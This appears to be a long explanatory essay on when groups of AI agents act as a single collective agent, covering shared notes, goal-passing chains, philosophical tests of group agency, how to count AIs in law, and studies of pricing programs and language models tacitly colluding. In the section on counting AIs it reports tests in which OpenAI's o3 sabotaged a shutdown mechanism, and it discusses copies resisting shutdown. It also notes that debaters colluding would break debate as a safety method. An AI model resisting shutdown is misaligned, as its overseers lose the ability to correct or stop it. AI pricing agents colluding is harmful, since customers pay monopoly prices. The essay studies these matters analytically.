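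Larger projects can work this way too. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini gave 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude the job of writing a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. No central agent assigned the work. An agent claimed a task by adding a small file to the shared codebase, and the other agents then had to pick different tasks. Together they wrote 100,000 lines of code, and the compiler could build the core of the Linux operating system. Again a person had chosen the aim, and the agents coordinated through the shared codebase.

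A shared record can also give agents a broad aim that nobody stated as one. Suppose the retailer's agents share a file of working notes. The buying agent writes that exclusive contracts have brought the best discounts. The pricing agent adds that low prices won the most customers in towns where other shops couldn't get timber, and the advertising agent adds that ads were cheapest in those towns. A month later the retailer replaces all three agents, and the new ones read the notes as company policy. When the cheaper supplier appears, the new buying agent turns it down because "we keep suppliers exclusive". Each note was a sensible remark about a narrow job, but together they work as an instruction to keep competitors weak. The message board OpenAI's agents used in July 2026 was also a shared record, and its contents could influence agents that hadn't helped write them.

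### Prices carry information nobody has in full

In the original story, prices linked the retailer's agents, which had no shared notes. Each agent saw one number change, such as the cost of ad space, and adjusted to it.

The economist Friedrich Hayek described the strength of this arrangement in 1945. When a raw material becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, even though most of them never learn what caused the shortage. If a forest fire raised the price of pine, the buying agent would switch to eucalyptus, the pricing agent would charge more for the remaining pine chairs, and some shoppers would choose metal ones. The system would use less pine without any of the agents hearing about the fire.

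This gives a group of narrow agents enormous scale and some flexibility, because the group can respond to events that none of its members know about. But the adjustments do not all serve one plan. If a new law banned exclusive timber contracts, the retailer's prices would rise, and the same signals that had helped it take over the market would help its competitors return.

For that reason, prices alone are a weak route to a collective agent, though they may be enough to produce a very large effect, much as humans came to dominate other species without planning to. Prices work more like a plan when the agents can anticipate and respond to one another's moves, which is the worry about pricing software.

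Selection can add the missing direction. Hammond and colleagues point out that developers and users keep, copy or discard AI agents according to how well they perform, and that this shapes the agents' behaviour much as evolution shapes animals. If the retailer tried fifty versions of its agents every quarter and kept the group with the largest market share, it might end up with a buying agent that refuses non-exclusive timber, because the versions that accepted it had been discarded. The broad aim would be in the test the owner used to choose between versions, and nothing inside the buying agent would need to refer to market share.

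### Short-lived agents hand their work on

Ngo and colleagues imagined an agent that launches successors that share its long-term goal. If those successors do the same, how long the chain can get depends on how reliably each agent passes on the goal.

Suppose each agent works for one stint and then passes the job to a successor. Each hand-off succeeds with probability p, and the project ends the first time one fails. The first stint always happens, the second happens with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. The average number of stints is therefore 1 + p + p² + …, which equals 1/(1 − p). The table applies this formula to agents that run for two hours each.

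| Chance that a hand-off succeeds | Average number of stints | Average length of project | Chance of reaching 100 stints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 40 hours | 0.6% |
| 99% | 100 | 200 hours | 37% |
| 99.75% | 400 | 800 hours | 78% |

Cutting the failure rate per hand-off from 5% to 1% makes the average project five times as long. The last row shows a chain with 95% reliability in which a second agent can try to pick up the work whenever the first attempt fails. It assumes that the two attempts fail independently, so both fail in only one of every 400 hand-offs. In practice, failures may not be independent, because unreadable notes would stop both agents.

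Long chains of sessions already exist. Carlini's compiler took 16 agents nearly 2,000 separate sessions, or about 125 per agent. Carlini assigned the project, and each new session could read the code written in earlier ones.

The calculation treats each hand-off as a success or a failure, but a project may also continue while its goal changes. Hammond and colleagues warn that goals can become distorted as agents delegate to one another. In a small experiment on how text degrades, they had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first the model correctly answered about 96% of factual questions about an article. By the eighth rewrite it answered under 60% correctly, a loss of roughly 6% of what remained at each step. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and notes meant for a successor should lose less than an article rewritten as a joke or for teenagers.

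When agents pass a goal along, which details they lose may matter more than how many. "Raise sales on our website this quarter, without selling below cost" contains three restrictions, and a hurried summary might keep only "raise sales". A narrow goal could thus become broad over a series of hand-offs without any agent intending it. This is a conjecture, and errors could just as easily make a goal narrower or turn it into nonsense. Ngo and colleagues had a simpler case in mind, in which the broad goal is in the base model from the start.

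Successors mainly add scale by letting a project run for longer. They also keep it coherent if they understand the notes in the same way. How flexible they can be depends on whether the notes explain the reason for each step. An agent that inherits only the line "renew the contract with the northern sawmill" can do little if the sawmill burns down, but one that also knows the contract was meant to keep timber from competitors can look for another way to do that.

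### Cooperation, competition and specialisation

How well any of these links works depends partly on how the agents learned to treat one another. In his 2020 analysis of agency, Ngo argued that if developers train the members of a group mainly to cooperate, the group is more likely to be a goal-directed agent, even if none of its members is very agentic. He also saw good reasons to expect some competition during training, which would make the group less coherent and might teach each member to seek influence in the short term to beat the others. If the members had never trained together, cooperation would depend on how well their existing skills carried over. Overall, Ngo leaned towards thinking that a group would be less goal-directed than a single system of equal intelligence, because its members' goals may conflict.

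Competition between groups can have the opposite effect. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) tested language models in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in some cases with rival teams. Several models cooperated especially often with their own team when they faced both repeated games and a rival team, though the effect varied by model. The retailer's agents, which may work against one another when they compete for budget, may have more reason to work together when they compete with another company's agents.

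Specialisation was the other factor in Ngo's analysis. If a group consists only of copies, we might predict how goal-directed it is just by examining the original. If its members have different skills, the group could be much more agentic than any of them. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes a similar claim. It measures agency by how well a system takes actions towards a goal, models their outcomes and adapts when those outcomes change, and it argues that interactions between much simpler members can give a system a lot of agency. For example, the retailer's buying agent sees suppliers but not shoppers, and the advertising agent sees the reverse. Once they are connected, the system can learn how a timber contract affects visits to the website.

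Ngo noted that people might more easily use some members of such a group safely without the rest. In the furniture story, removing the advertising agent would break the loop, because the visitors it brought in paid for the larger timber orders. Removing it would help much less if the three agents were copies of a general model with a broad goal, since either of the other two could learn to buy the ads.

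## When does a group count as one agent?

Agents can affect one another and produce one large effect without forming a single agent. In a traffic jam, for example, thousands of drivers affect one another, but nobody predicts the jam by assigning it a goal. We therefore need a way to tell when a group does count as one agent. Philosophers worked on this problem for committees, courts and companies before anyone applied it to AI.

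### Why a group may have to overrule its majority

List and Pettit's account, as Jørgensen and colleagues summarise it, treats a group as an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it and a capacity to process both. Such a group needs a way to form beliefs, and the obvious one is voting. But majority voting can give a group circular preferences, as Condorcet's example showed, and it can also give a group contradictory beliefs.

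Suppose the retailer's three agents vote on a contract with a new sawmill. Company policy is to sign if the price is low enough and the sawmill can deliver by spring, and not otherwise.

| Agent | Is the price low enough? | Can the sawmill deliver by spring? | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pricing | Yes | No | No |
| Advertising | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

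Each agent is consistent, but a group that adopted all three majority views would contradict itself. The group could vote only on the two conditions and let company policy determine whether to sign, but it would then sign a contract that most of its members oppose. If it voted only on signing, it would reject the contract without a reason that most of its members accept. To hold consistent views on all three questions, the group has to overrule a majority on at least one of them.

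A group can even act against the wishes of all its members. If signing requires three conditions to hold and each of three agents doubts a different one, every agent opposes signing. But each condition still passes by two votes to one, so a group that votes on the conditions signs.

Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* takes a similar case from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, in which three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or a forced confession. One judge finds only that the evidence was inadmissible, another finds only that the confession was forced, and the third finds neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, although a majority rejects each ground for it. List and Pettit conclude from such cases that we can't always infer a group's views from its members' views, and that we sometimes have to treat the group as an agent in its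 own right. They don't think this makes the group mysterious, since it is still just its members, organised in a certain way.

Others doubt that the puzzle supports this conclusion. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test that found no break between the attitudes of groups and those of their members. It attributes the puzzle to a difference between the rationality we expect of individuals and of majority voting. On that reading, the puzzle is relevant to how we design institutions but not to whether groups have minds. Members can also vote tactically. The pricing agent, which opposes the contract, could vote that the price is too high even if it believes otherwise. The vote on price would then fail, and the retailer would not sign. Anyone who mistook this result for the retailer's honest belief about the price might predict its next decision badly.

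The puzzle may also be uncommon among AI agents. If three agents each accept or reject two conditions independently and with even odds, the clash arises in 6 of 64 cases, or about 9%. Copies of one base model with the same information will mostly agree, so the clash should arise less often among them.

### A test based on prediction

Jørgensen and colleagues ask whether we can predict what a group will do by treating it as one agent, rather than how the group forms its views. They use causal games to make the question precise. A causal game is a diagram whose variables are decisions, chance events or payoffs, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. In the retailer's diagram, an arrow might run from the choice of ad to the number of visits, and another from visits to sales.

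Each variable also has a mechanism, the rule that determines its value. A decision's mechanism is the agent's policy, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation it could observe. Policies can respond to other mechanisms, including other agents' policies. For example, if the pricing agent starts holding its prices instead of clearing old stock, the advertising agent may start promoting different chairs.

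The paper illustrates this with an old puzzle about a couple planning an evening. Both would rather go out together than apart, but one prefers opera and the other football. Going together is worth 2 to the person whose favourite is chosen and 1 to the other, and going separately is worth nothing to either. Each person's policy is a probability of choosing opera, which depends on the other's policy. Three pairs of policies are stable: both choose opera, both choose football, or each picks their own favourite two-thirds of the time.

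A policy is a best response if no other available policy would give a higher expected utility with everything else fixed. Jørgensen and colleagues count a decision-maker as an agent with a particular utility function if its policy is a best response in every context, that is, whatever the other mechanisms are. A buying agent that gets the cheapest timber today must also switch suppliers in the cases where another would be cheaper. The agent is non-trivial if its behaviour differs between at least two contexts, even when it observes the same things. Dennett's lectern fails this last requirement because it stays put whatever happens.

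To apply the test to a group, we need a detailed model with several decision-makers and a simpler one with a single decision-maker in their place. We also need a translation between them, which covers three things:

- which variables in the detailed model each simple variable stands for
- how to convert their values
- how to convert any change that someone makes to the mechanisms.

Suppose a government bans exclusive timber contracts. We can work out the result in the detailed model and translate it into the terms of the simple model, or we can translate the ban first and then work out the result in the simple model. If both methods give the same probabilities for every change that the translation covers, including no change, the simple model is a valid abstraction. If its single decision-maker also responds rationally to some goal, we can treat the group as an agent with that goal.

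### Two parts that make a whole

Many AI systems learn with an actor-critic method, in which an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. Training adjusts the actor to get the highest prediction from the critic and the critic to predict accurately, so neither component is directly trained to maximise the reward.

Suppose the retailer uses such a pair to choose between two ads, and the reward is a sale. A plain ad brings 20% of the people who see it to the website, and a discount ad brings 60%. Half of the people who visit the website buy a chair, and 10% of the others buy one in a physical shop. The critic works out the chance of a sale for each ad:

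- Plain ad: 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18
- Discount ad: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34

The actor chooses the discount ad because the critic's prediction for it is higher. Suppose a fault in the website's checkout then cuts the share of visitors who buy to 5%. The critic's predictions become 0.09 for the plain ad and 0.07 for the discount ad, so the actor switches to the plain ad. Whatever the visiting and buying rates, the actor picks the ad with the better chance of a sale, as a single agent trying to sell chairs would.

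Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the one-agent model is a valid abstraction of the pair, and that its agent maximises reward. This settles a puzzle from earlier work on the method. A standard test of incentives, applied to the two-part diagram, suggests that neither component has any reason to influence whether people visit the website, which is the step between the action and the reward. Yet the system as a whole clearly does, and the one-agent model explains why, since an agent that wants sales has a reason to send people to a website where they buy.

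The result has limits. The critic's payoff depends only on the ad that the actor chose, so the model relies on the assumption that the critic is also accurate about the other ad. The one-agent model has no variable for the critic, so it can't predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic's predictions. The pair is a clear case of a unified group with a goal that neither member has, but that goal is no broader than the reward its designers chose, so the pair isn't an example of a group with a broad goal.

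### A shared goal is not enough

Two agents with exactly the same goal can still fail to act as one. Jørgensen and colleagues describe two agents that each choose 0 or 1 and receive the same payoff, which is 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if they differ. A single agent that controlled both choices would always choose 1 for both and receive 2. But if two separate agents are both choosing 0, neither can do better by changing alone, so they may stay there. A model that treats the pair as one agent leaves out that possibility, so it is not a valid abstraction.

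The answer changes if each agent assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. Each then chooses 1, and the pair behaves like a single agent. So whether a group counts as one agent can depend on how its members reason about one another, as well as on what they want. Kundu and colleagues' experiments on copies also suggest this.

### Ruling out a collective agent

For safety, it would be useful to show in advance that a group can't be an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove one result of this kind. A decision-maker in the simple model is not a non-trivial agent if three conditions hold:

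1. The simple model is a strong abstraction, which means that every setting of its mechanisms corresponds to some change that we could make in the detailed model.
2. The translation keeps all the information on which the group's decision directly depends, and never merges two different situations into one.
3. The policies of the members behind that decision are fixed, and do not respond to any other mechanism.

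The proof starts with any two contexts in the simple model, which the first condition lets us reproduce in the detailed model. The members follow the same policies in both, so they behave the same way whenever they observe the same things. The translation loses none of what they observe, so the group must also behave the same way in both contexts. A non-trivial agent would have to behave differently in at least two contexts.

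The second condition matters because omitting details can make a fixed policy appear to change. Suppose a program lowers chair prices on rainy days, and our simple model leaves out the weather. In a wet year, the retailer would seem to have adopted a low-price strategy, although the program's rule had not changed.

Real groups will often fail these conditions. The termite-inspired robots follow fixed rules while building, but describing the whole crew as one builder would probably leave out what each robot senses, so the proposition may not apply to them. Agents that learn, or that work out new policies when others change theirs, fail the third condition, and these are the groups that worry safety researchers most. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results like this could eventually help with AI debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a judge can find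 the truth. Debate stops working if the opponents collude. The proposition could rule out collusion only between debaters with fixed policies, so ruling it out between debaters that adapt to each other would require a stronger result.

### Countries that vote like one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated groups that might only approximately act as one agent. They created five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, and each country voted on how much to pollute. Citizens gained from their own country's pollution up to a point and lost from the five countries' total. A citizen's utility was aq − bq² − dQ², where q is their own country's pollution, Q is the total, and a, b and d vary from person to person.

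The simpler model replaced each country's citizens with a single agent whose utility had the same form. The researchers then changed how much citizens valued pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. They trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to translate these changes into changes in each country's utility, then tested it on 500 new ones. They compared the results with a baseline that always predicted no change in pollution levels.

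| How each country decides | Average error, countries as agents | Average error, baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens state their preferences, and payments make honesty worthwhile | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The first result follows partly from the setup. When reports are honest, the country chooses the pollution level that maximizes its citizens' total utility, and the citizens' utility functions add up to a function of the same form. A perfect translation therefore exists, and the remaining error comes from learning it. The median voting result is more informative because the setup didn't guarantee that one utility function per country would work so well.

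The result for random dictators is harder to interpret. Once a dictator has been picked, the country acts exactly like one person. The model does badly partly because nobody can know who the next dictator will be, a problem any model would have.

The baseline is also a weak comparison because it ignores the change in citizens' preferences. Beating it shows that the country-as-agent model responds to such changes, but not that it predicts better than a model without goals. By Dennett's standard, predicting better than a model without goals is what would justify calling a country an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation as a proof of concept and so far only outline how to apply the method to groups of language-model agents.

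### Many goals fit the same behaviour

All tests based on behaviour share a weakness, because we could describe anything as a rational agent with a constant utility function. Such an agent values every possible outcome equally, so whatever it does is a best response. Jørgensen and colleagues reply that this description yields no false predictions, but also no informative ones, which is why they separate non-trivial agents from the rest.

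Their requirement excludes things that never change their behaviour, but it still allows arbitrary changes. If a pricing program switched arbitrarily between rules whenever a supplier changed its terms, it would count as a non-trivial agent, because its behaviour would differ between contexts and a constant utility function would make every switch a best response. So calling a group an agent tells us little unless we also say what it is trying to achieve, and can use that goal to make predictions that could turn out wrong.

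Even then, several goals may fit. For example, low costs and market dominance both fit until the non-exclusive timber supplier appeared. The abstraction test helps tell such goals apart because it compares models across many changes, not just on past behaviour.

It works less well for telling broad goals from narrow ones, because testers can rarely create the conditions in which the two would lead to different behavior. A group might act exactly as if it had a narrow goal in every practical test and still have a broader one.

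### Accounts that demand more

Many philosophers think a group needs more than predictable behaviour. Searle, Bratman and others base joint action on shared intentions, and some accounts require the members to understand something of one another's minds. Two people carrying a table each intend that they carry it together, and each adjusts to the other's aims. *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) contrasts List and Pettit's idea of the group as an agent with the psychologist Michael Tomasello's research on how people align their intentions. For List and Pettit, the members must coordinate their intentions and the group must also form attitudes of its own, which usually takes a procedure for reaching decisions.

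A group can meet one of these standards and fail another. Agents linked only by prices have no shared intention and no joint procedure, but they could in principle pass the predictive test. A country ruled by random dictators has a clear procedure, yet it failed the predictive test in the simulation.

The predictive test suits a safety researcher who wants to know what a group will do next, because a group can do harm without any member intending it. A decision procedure matters more to someone who wants to change the group, because they can alter the procedure. Neither may be enough to settle who is to blame. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, compares group agents with AI systems because both are non-human, goal-directed and able to affect society. He asks whether people are always responsible for what such entities do, or whether the entities could bear responsibility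 themselves.

### Agents made of agents

So far the question has been when one agent can replace several. Jan Kulveit, in *Hierarchical Agency*, wants a theory that describes the group and its members as agents at the same time. A company is made of departments, which are made of people, and it is often useful to treat every level as an agent. Kulveit argues that AI safety lacks good mathematics for this. He compares this to the time before game theory, when people knew a great deal about conflict and cooperation, but the knowledge was scattered among military strategy, gambling and board games.

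Kulveit thinks a good theory would meet three requirements. It would describe the whole and the parts with the same kind of mathematical object, so that a group of agents is itself an agent rather than something else, such as a contract. That object would represent something like beliefs and goals. The theory would also be able to describe real situations, such as a conflict between the whole and its parts, a company that wants its employees to be more loyal, or a group that gains agency at its members' expense. He thinks active inference, a theory from neuroscience that describes agents in terms of beliefs and prediction, comes closer to this than most theories because it can describe every level in the same terms.

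Jørgensen and colleagues' framework meets some of the criteria on this list. An agent in their simple model is the same kind of object as an agent in the detailed one, and both have utility functions. But the two levels are in separate models, so although we can replace three retail agents with one retailer, an abstraction doesn't directly describe the retailer putting pressure on its own buying agent. Kulveit most wants to capture this sort of relationship.

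A reader's comment under Kulveit's essay offers a small model of what he calls for. In this model, a choice counts as intentional only if some combination of beliefs and goals would make it the single best choice. Suppose two agents each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. If both toss, we can explain each toss separately, because an agent may believe that its opponent would predict any fixed choice. But no goal makes two tosses the single best plan for the pair. The tosses produce four equally likely outcomes, and their average value can't exceed that of the best one, which the pair could choose directly. The two agents therefore have individual intentions but no collective one.

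This definition also rules out constant utility functions, which make every choice equally good, so no choice is the single best. A drawback is that an agent indifferent between its two best plans would have no intention, whichever one it carried out.

### How many agents are there?

To test whether a group acts as one agent, we first have to decide what belongs to the group. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) treat this as a legal problem in *How to Count AIs*. They imagine a person in 2030 who asks an AI assistant to speed up a home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, which consult models from other companies and a mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because something in the chain has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AIs involved no longer exist, and the assistant and its copies might count as 18 agents, one agent, or part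 of a larger one.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's actions to a responsible person, from "thick" identification, which sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals, so that penalties can influence the AI systems themselves. Thick identification requires a way to count agents, and the example of a pair of twins shows why the count has to be based on goals.

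Whether two people count as one agent or two can depend on how their goals are related. Suppose Betty misbehaves but her twin Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law must treat the twins as two agents. But if each twin is content as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on. To deter them, the law has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

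Agents are hard to count in AI systems in ways that don't arise with human twins. An agent can split into a swarm within seconds, and the swarm can include models from different companies. Its members may exist for only a few minutes. Developers can replace an agent's model, instructions and memories one at a time until nothing of the original is left. They can also copy different parts to two successors. Nobody can reliably read a model's goals from its internal workings, so investigators have to infer them from behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour.

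Copies of an AI system may not share a goal even if they have identical instructions. If each copy's goal is for the user to get help, any copy can achieve it for all of them, but if each copy's goal is to be the one that helps, they compete. Philosophers call the second kind of goal indexical because it refers to the agent that has it.

If every copy of a model shares one goal, ending a single conversation does little to obstruct that goal, but a copy with its own goal may have a reason to resist shutdown. Arbel and colleagues cite tests in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, told models to allow a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. It resisted less when the instruction referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more often when the researchers told them that this was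 the only copy and that it would never run again.

Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models care about what happens to their copies. The evidence is weak because the warning combined two pieces of information, and a model that didn't care about its copies might still react to hearing that it would never run again. The question still matters in practice, because Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its models, the numbers that training produces, partly to reduce resistance to shutdown. That promise can reassure an agent only if a model run from those weights would share its goals. If the agent is one conversation, or a swarm with a shared memory, it may lose what it was trying to protect even if the weights are kept.

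Arbel and colleagues propose creating a new kind of company, the "A-corp", rather than trying to count agents by inspecting them. People would own an A-corp and AI systems would run it. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts and be sued, and every official action would need its digital certificate. The AI managers would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals, since other systems might waste the company's resources or break the law in its name. Companies whose managers chose badly would tend to run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect that, over time, each surviving A-corp would come to act as one agent with coherent goals, and that the law could influence it through fines and lawsuits.

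The proposal would make AI groups easier to count by making them more unified. It would also give them a reason to guard their resources and let them outlast any of their members. Those traits help the law hold a group accountable, but they would also help a group pursue a broad goal if it acquired one.

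## Do competing pricing programs behave like a single monopolist?

Suppose a rival furniture shop survives and also uses a program to set its prices. Each program sets prices to earn profit only for its own shop. The programs can't send each other messages, but each can detect the other's prices, and that can be enough for them to coordinate. If both keep prices high, customers may pay almost as much as if one company owned both shops. Economists call it tacit collusion when sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement.

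Pricing is the clearest case to measure because economists can calculate what a single owner of all the shops would charge. For most other groups of agents, nobody has an equally precise standard for what acting as one agent would look like.

### A profit index

The profit index shows how far a group of sellers has moved from competing towards earning what a single owner would:

Profit index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

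An index of 0 means the sellers earn what they would by competing, and an index of 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist would.

Suppose two shops sell identical chairs that cost them $10 each, and the price in dollars is 100 minus the total number of chairs they stock. If one shop stocks 30 chairs, the other makes a profit of q × (60 − q) by stocking q chairs, which is highest when q is also 30. When both stock 30, neither can gain by changing its stock alone, so this is the competitive equilibrium. A single owner of both shops would make a profit of Q × (90 − Q) from a total of Q chairs, which is highest when Q is 45.

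| | Chairs sold | Price | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive equilibrium | 60 | $40 | $1,800 |
| Monopoly | 45 | $55 | $2,025 |
| Observed | 50 | $50 | $2,000 |

If the price settles at $50, the index is 200 ÷ 225, or about 0.89. The price has risen only two-thirds of the way to the monopoly level, but profit changes little near its peak, so the index can be high before the price reaches that level.

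Two separate shops would find this outcome hard to maintain. Each sells 25 chairs and earns $1,000. If one stocks 32 instead, the price falls to $43, and that shop earns $1,056 while the other earns $825. A single owner would not make this change because total profit falls, but a separate shop has a reason to make it unless the other will respond. If both shops then stock 30 chairs for one round before returning to 25, the shop that first stocked extra chairs earns $900 in that round instead of $1,000. It loses $100 after gaining $56, which leaves it $44 worse off than if it had kept to 25.

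### Programs that learn by trial and error

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs could learn this kind of response. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table of scores. Each score estimates the long-run profit from charging a certain price in a certain situation, which here meant the two prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, there were 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each round, a program updated one score. In the main case the rule was:

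New score = 0.85 × old score + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best score in the new situation)

The 0.95 means a dollar in the next round counts as 95 cents now. If the old score was 100, the profit was 6 and the best score in the new situation was 110, the new score would be about 101.6. The programs also tried prices at random to find good ones they had scored too low. They did this in every round at first, in about 67% of rounds after 100,000 rounds, and in 2% after a million.

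The programs had no instructions to collude and no description of the market. Over 1,000 sessions, pairs of them reached an average index of 0.85. The average stayed between 0.70 and 0.90 across different learning speeds and amounts of experimentation.

High profits don't prove collusion, because programs that learn badly can also get stuck at high prices. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single round, then let both programs set their own prices again. The other program cut its price in the next round, and prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut reduced the first program's long-run profit. After a small cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again, which punishment would explain but a simple drift back to the old prices would not.

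Programs that gave little weight to future profits had much less to lose from such punishments. When a dollar in the next round counted as only 35 cents, the index fell to 0.16. This also suggests that the high prices did not result just from a failure to learn.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations did not announce when they adopted it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred the dates from sudden changes in how stations set prices. They measured how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to competitors, and how it responded to oil prices and to the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks (method described in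 Clark and Ershov, 2023). About a fifth of stations qualified.

Stations that adopted the software might have raised their margins without it, perhaps because local demand was growing. To allow for this, the researchers predicted whether each station would adopt the software from the share of its brand's stations that had done so, because a brand's policy is less likely than a single station's decision to depend on local conditions.

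Assad and colleagues found that adopting pricing software raised margins only at gas stations with local competitors. If the software had merely set better prices, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted it.

Both versions of the study found a larger increase in small markets where every station adopted, but their percentages differ, so this pattern is more certain than any one figure. In the 2020 working paper, Assad and colleagues reported an increase of 9% at stations with competitors and 28% in two-station markets where both adopted. Hammond and colleagues quote those figures, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review of the field, attributes the 28% to the 2024 publication. But Clark and Ershov, summarising the version the journal accepted, give roughly 15% on average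 and almost 40% in two- and three-station markets where all adopted. A notice from MSI (2024), a marketing research institute, for a talk by Ershov gives 30% for those markets.

Converting any of these figures into a profit index would require knowing what a monopolist would have earned. But there are other signs of coordination. Clark and Ershov report that where all stations had adopted pricing programs, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a critical review, notes that margins rose only some time after adoption, which would be consistent with the programs learning.

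The study's data did not show whether competing stations used the same software. Harrington (2024) reports that many German stations adopted software from one company, a2i Systems. If one supplier's program set prices for several competitors using data from all of them, it would resemble an orchestrator. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (2026) studies a similar arrangement in electricity markets, where competing batteries rely on bidding software from a few companies. It argues that sharing a provider makes competitors' behaviour correlated. The petrol study is therefore good evidence that software weakened competition, but weaker evidence that independent programs learned to cooperate.

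### Language models as sellers

Calvano and colleagues' programs learned slowly, taking an average of 850,000 rounds to settle down with middling settings, or about eight years at five minutes a round. Their profits began to rise much earlier, and a company could train its program in a simulation before using it. But when the researchers gave trained programs new partners, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the way in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

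Language models are already trained before they start setting prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds per run, in the market that Calvano and colleagues had simulated. Each agent's instructions were to maximise its firm's long-run profit, with no suggestion of collusion and no mention that the competitor was also a program. GPT-4 kept no memory between rounds, so each agent wrote notes on its plans and insights for use in the next one. In tests with a single seller, all 12 runs with notes settled on the most profitable price, compared with 6 of 12 without notes.

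The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One included a reminder not to undermine profitability, and the other included a statement that a firm usually sells more when it charges less than its competitor. Both led to prices above the competitive level, and the profitability reminder brought profits close to those of a monopolist.

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the test with a newer model, GPT-5.2, using the profitability reminder. Each firm earned 27.19 on average, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly. The index was therefore 4.90 ÷ 11.46, or about 0.43. The table compares this with other results from the same basic market.

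| Sellers | Profit index |
|---|---|
| Two Q-learning programs | 0.85 |
| Three Q-learning programs | 0.64 |
| Four Q-learning programs | 0.56 |
| Two GPT-4 agents, told that undercutting sells more | 0.55 |
| Two GPT-5.2 agents, reminded about profitability | 0.43 |

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues searched the GPT-4 agents' plans for mentions of price wars. Of the 239 sentences they found, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding a price war than to starting one. They then went back to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence advising it to avoid a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 5% of the gap between cost and the monopoly price. Advice to undercut lowered the price by about as much. The notes therefore influenced prices, but too little to explain the whole increase.

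Actual retaliation was mild. With the profitability reminder, if the competitor's price was a dollar lower in one round, the agent's next price tended to be about ten cents lower. With the other instructions, the difference was about two cents. The expectation of price wars may have done more to keep prices up than actual price wars did.

Another possible explanation is that both sellers ran on GPT-4, and copies of one model may make similar choices without responding to each other. The agents didn't know they were copies, so they couldn't deliberately reason like Hofstadter's players, but they may still have shared a caution about cutting prices. The retaliation suggests that they also reacted to each other, although we can't tell from the experiment how much each mechanism contributed.

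### When coordination breaks down

Results also depend on how many programs compete and whether they are of the same type. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) tested language models that put a high value on future profits. Prices rose by 22% with two sellers and 36% with three, but only by 11% with four and 3% with five. When a language model faced a Q-learning program, the two did not reach sustained collusion within 1,000 rounds, and prices stayed near the competitive level. This fits the idea that similar sellers coordinate more easily, but 1,000 rounds is very little time for Q-learning, so slow learning could explain some of the result.

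In the same study, short-sighted language models priced competitively, as economic theory predicts. But when Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit was better than later profit, the agents' average profit hardly changed. Their plans mentioned price wars more often, perhaps because the instruction drew their attention to the future.

Most of these simulated markets are much simpler than real ones. Each firm sells one product, and nothing changes except prices. Calvano and colleagues added some complications one at a time. Random changes in demand lowered the index only to between 0.70 and 0.80, depending on the size of the changes. Coordination weakened most when one seller kept entering and leaving the market, which lowered the index below 0.60 and made price cuts profitable in a sizeable share of cases.

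Giving the programs more to decide can also change the result. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model sellers that could supply several goods divided the market between them. This suggests that agents can coordinate by doing different things, as well as by all charging high prices.

Coordination isn't always bad for customers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) found evidence that prices may be lower when programs set both prices and advertising bids and customers find it hard to search for alternatives. Sellers that stop outbidding each other for adverts spend less, and they may gain by passing some of the savings on to customers. If the two furniture shops' programs also bought their adverts, a study of chair prices alone could miss the coordination.

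### How much like one firm?

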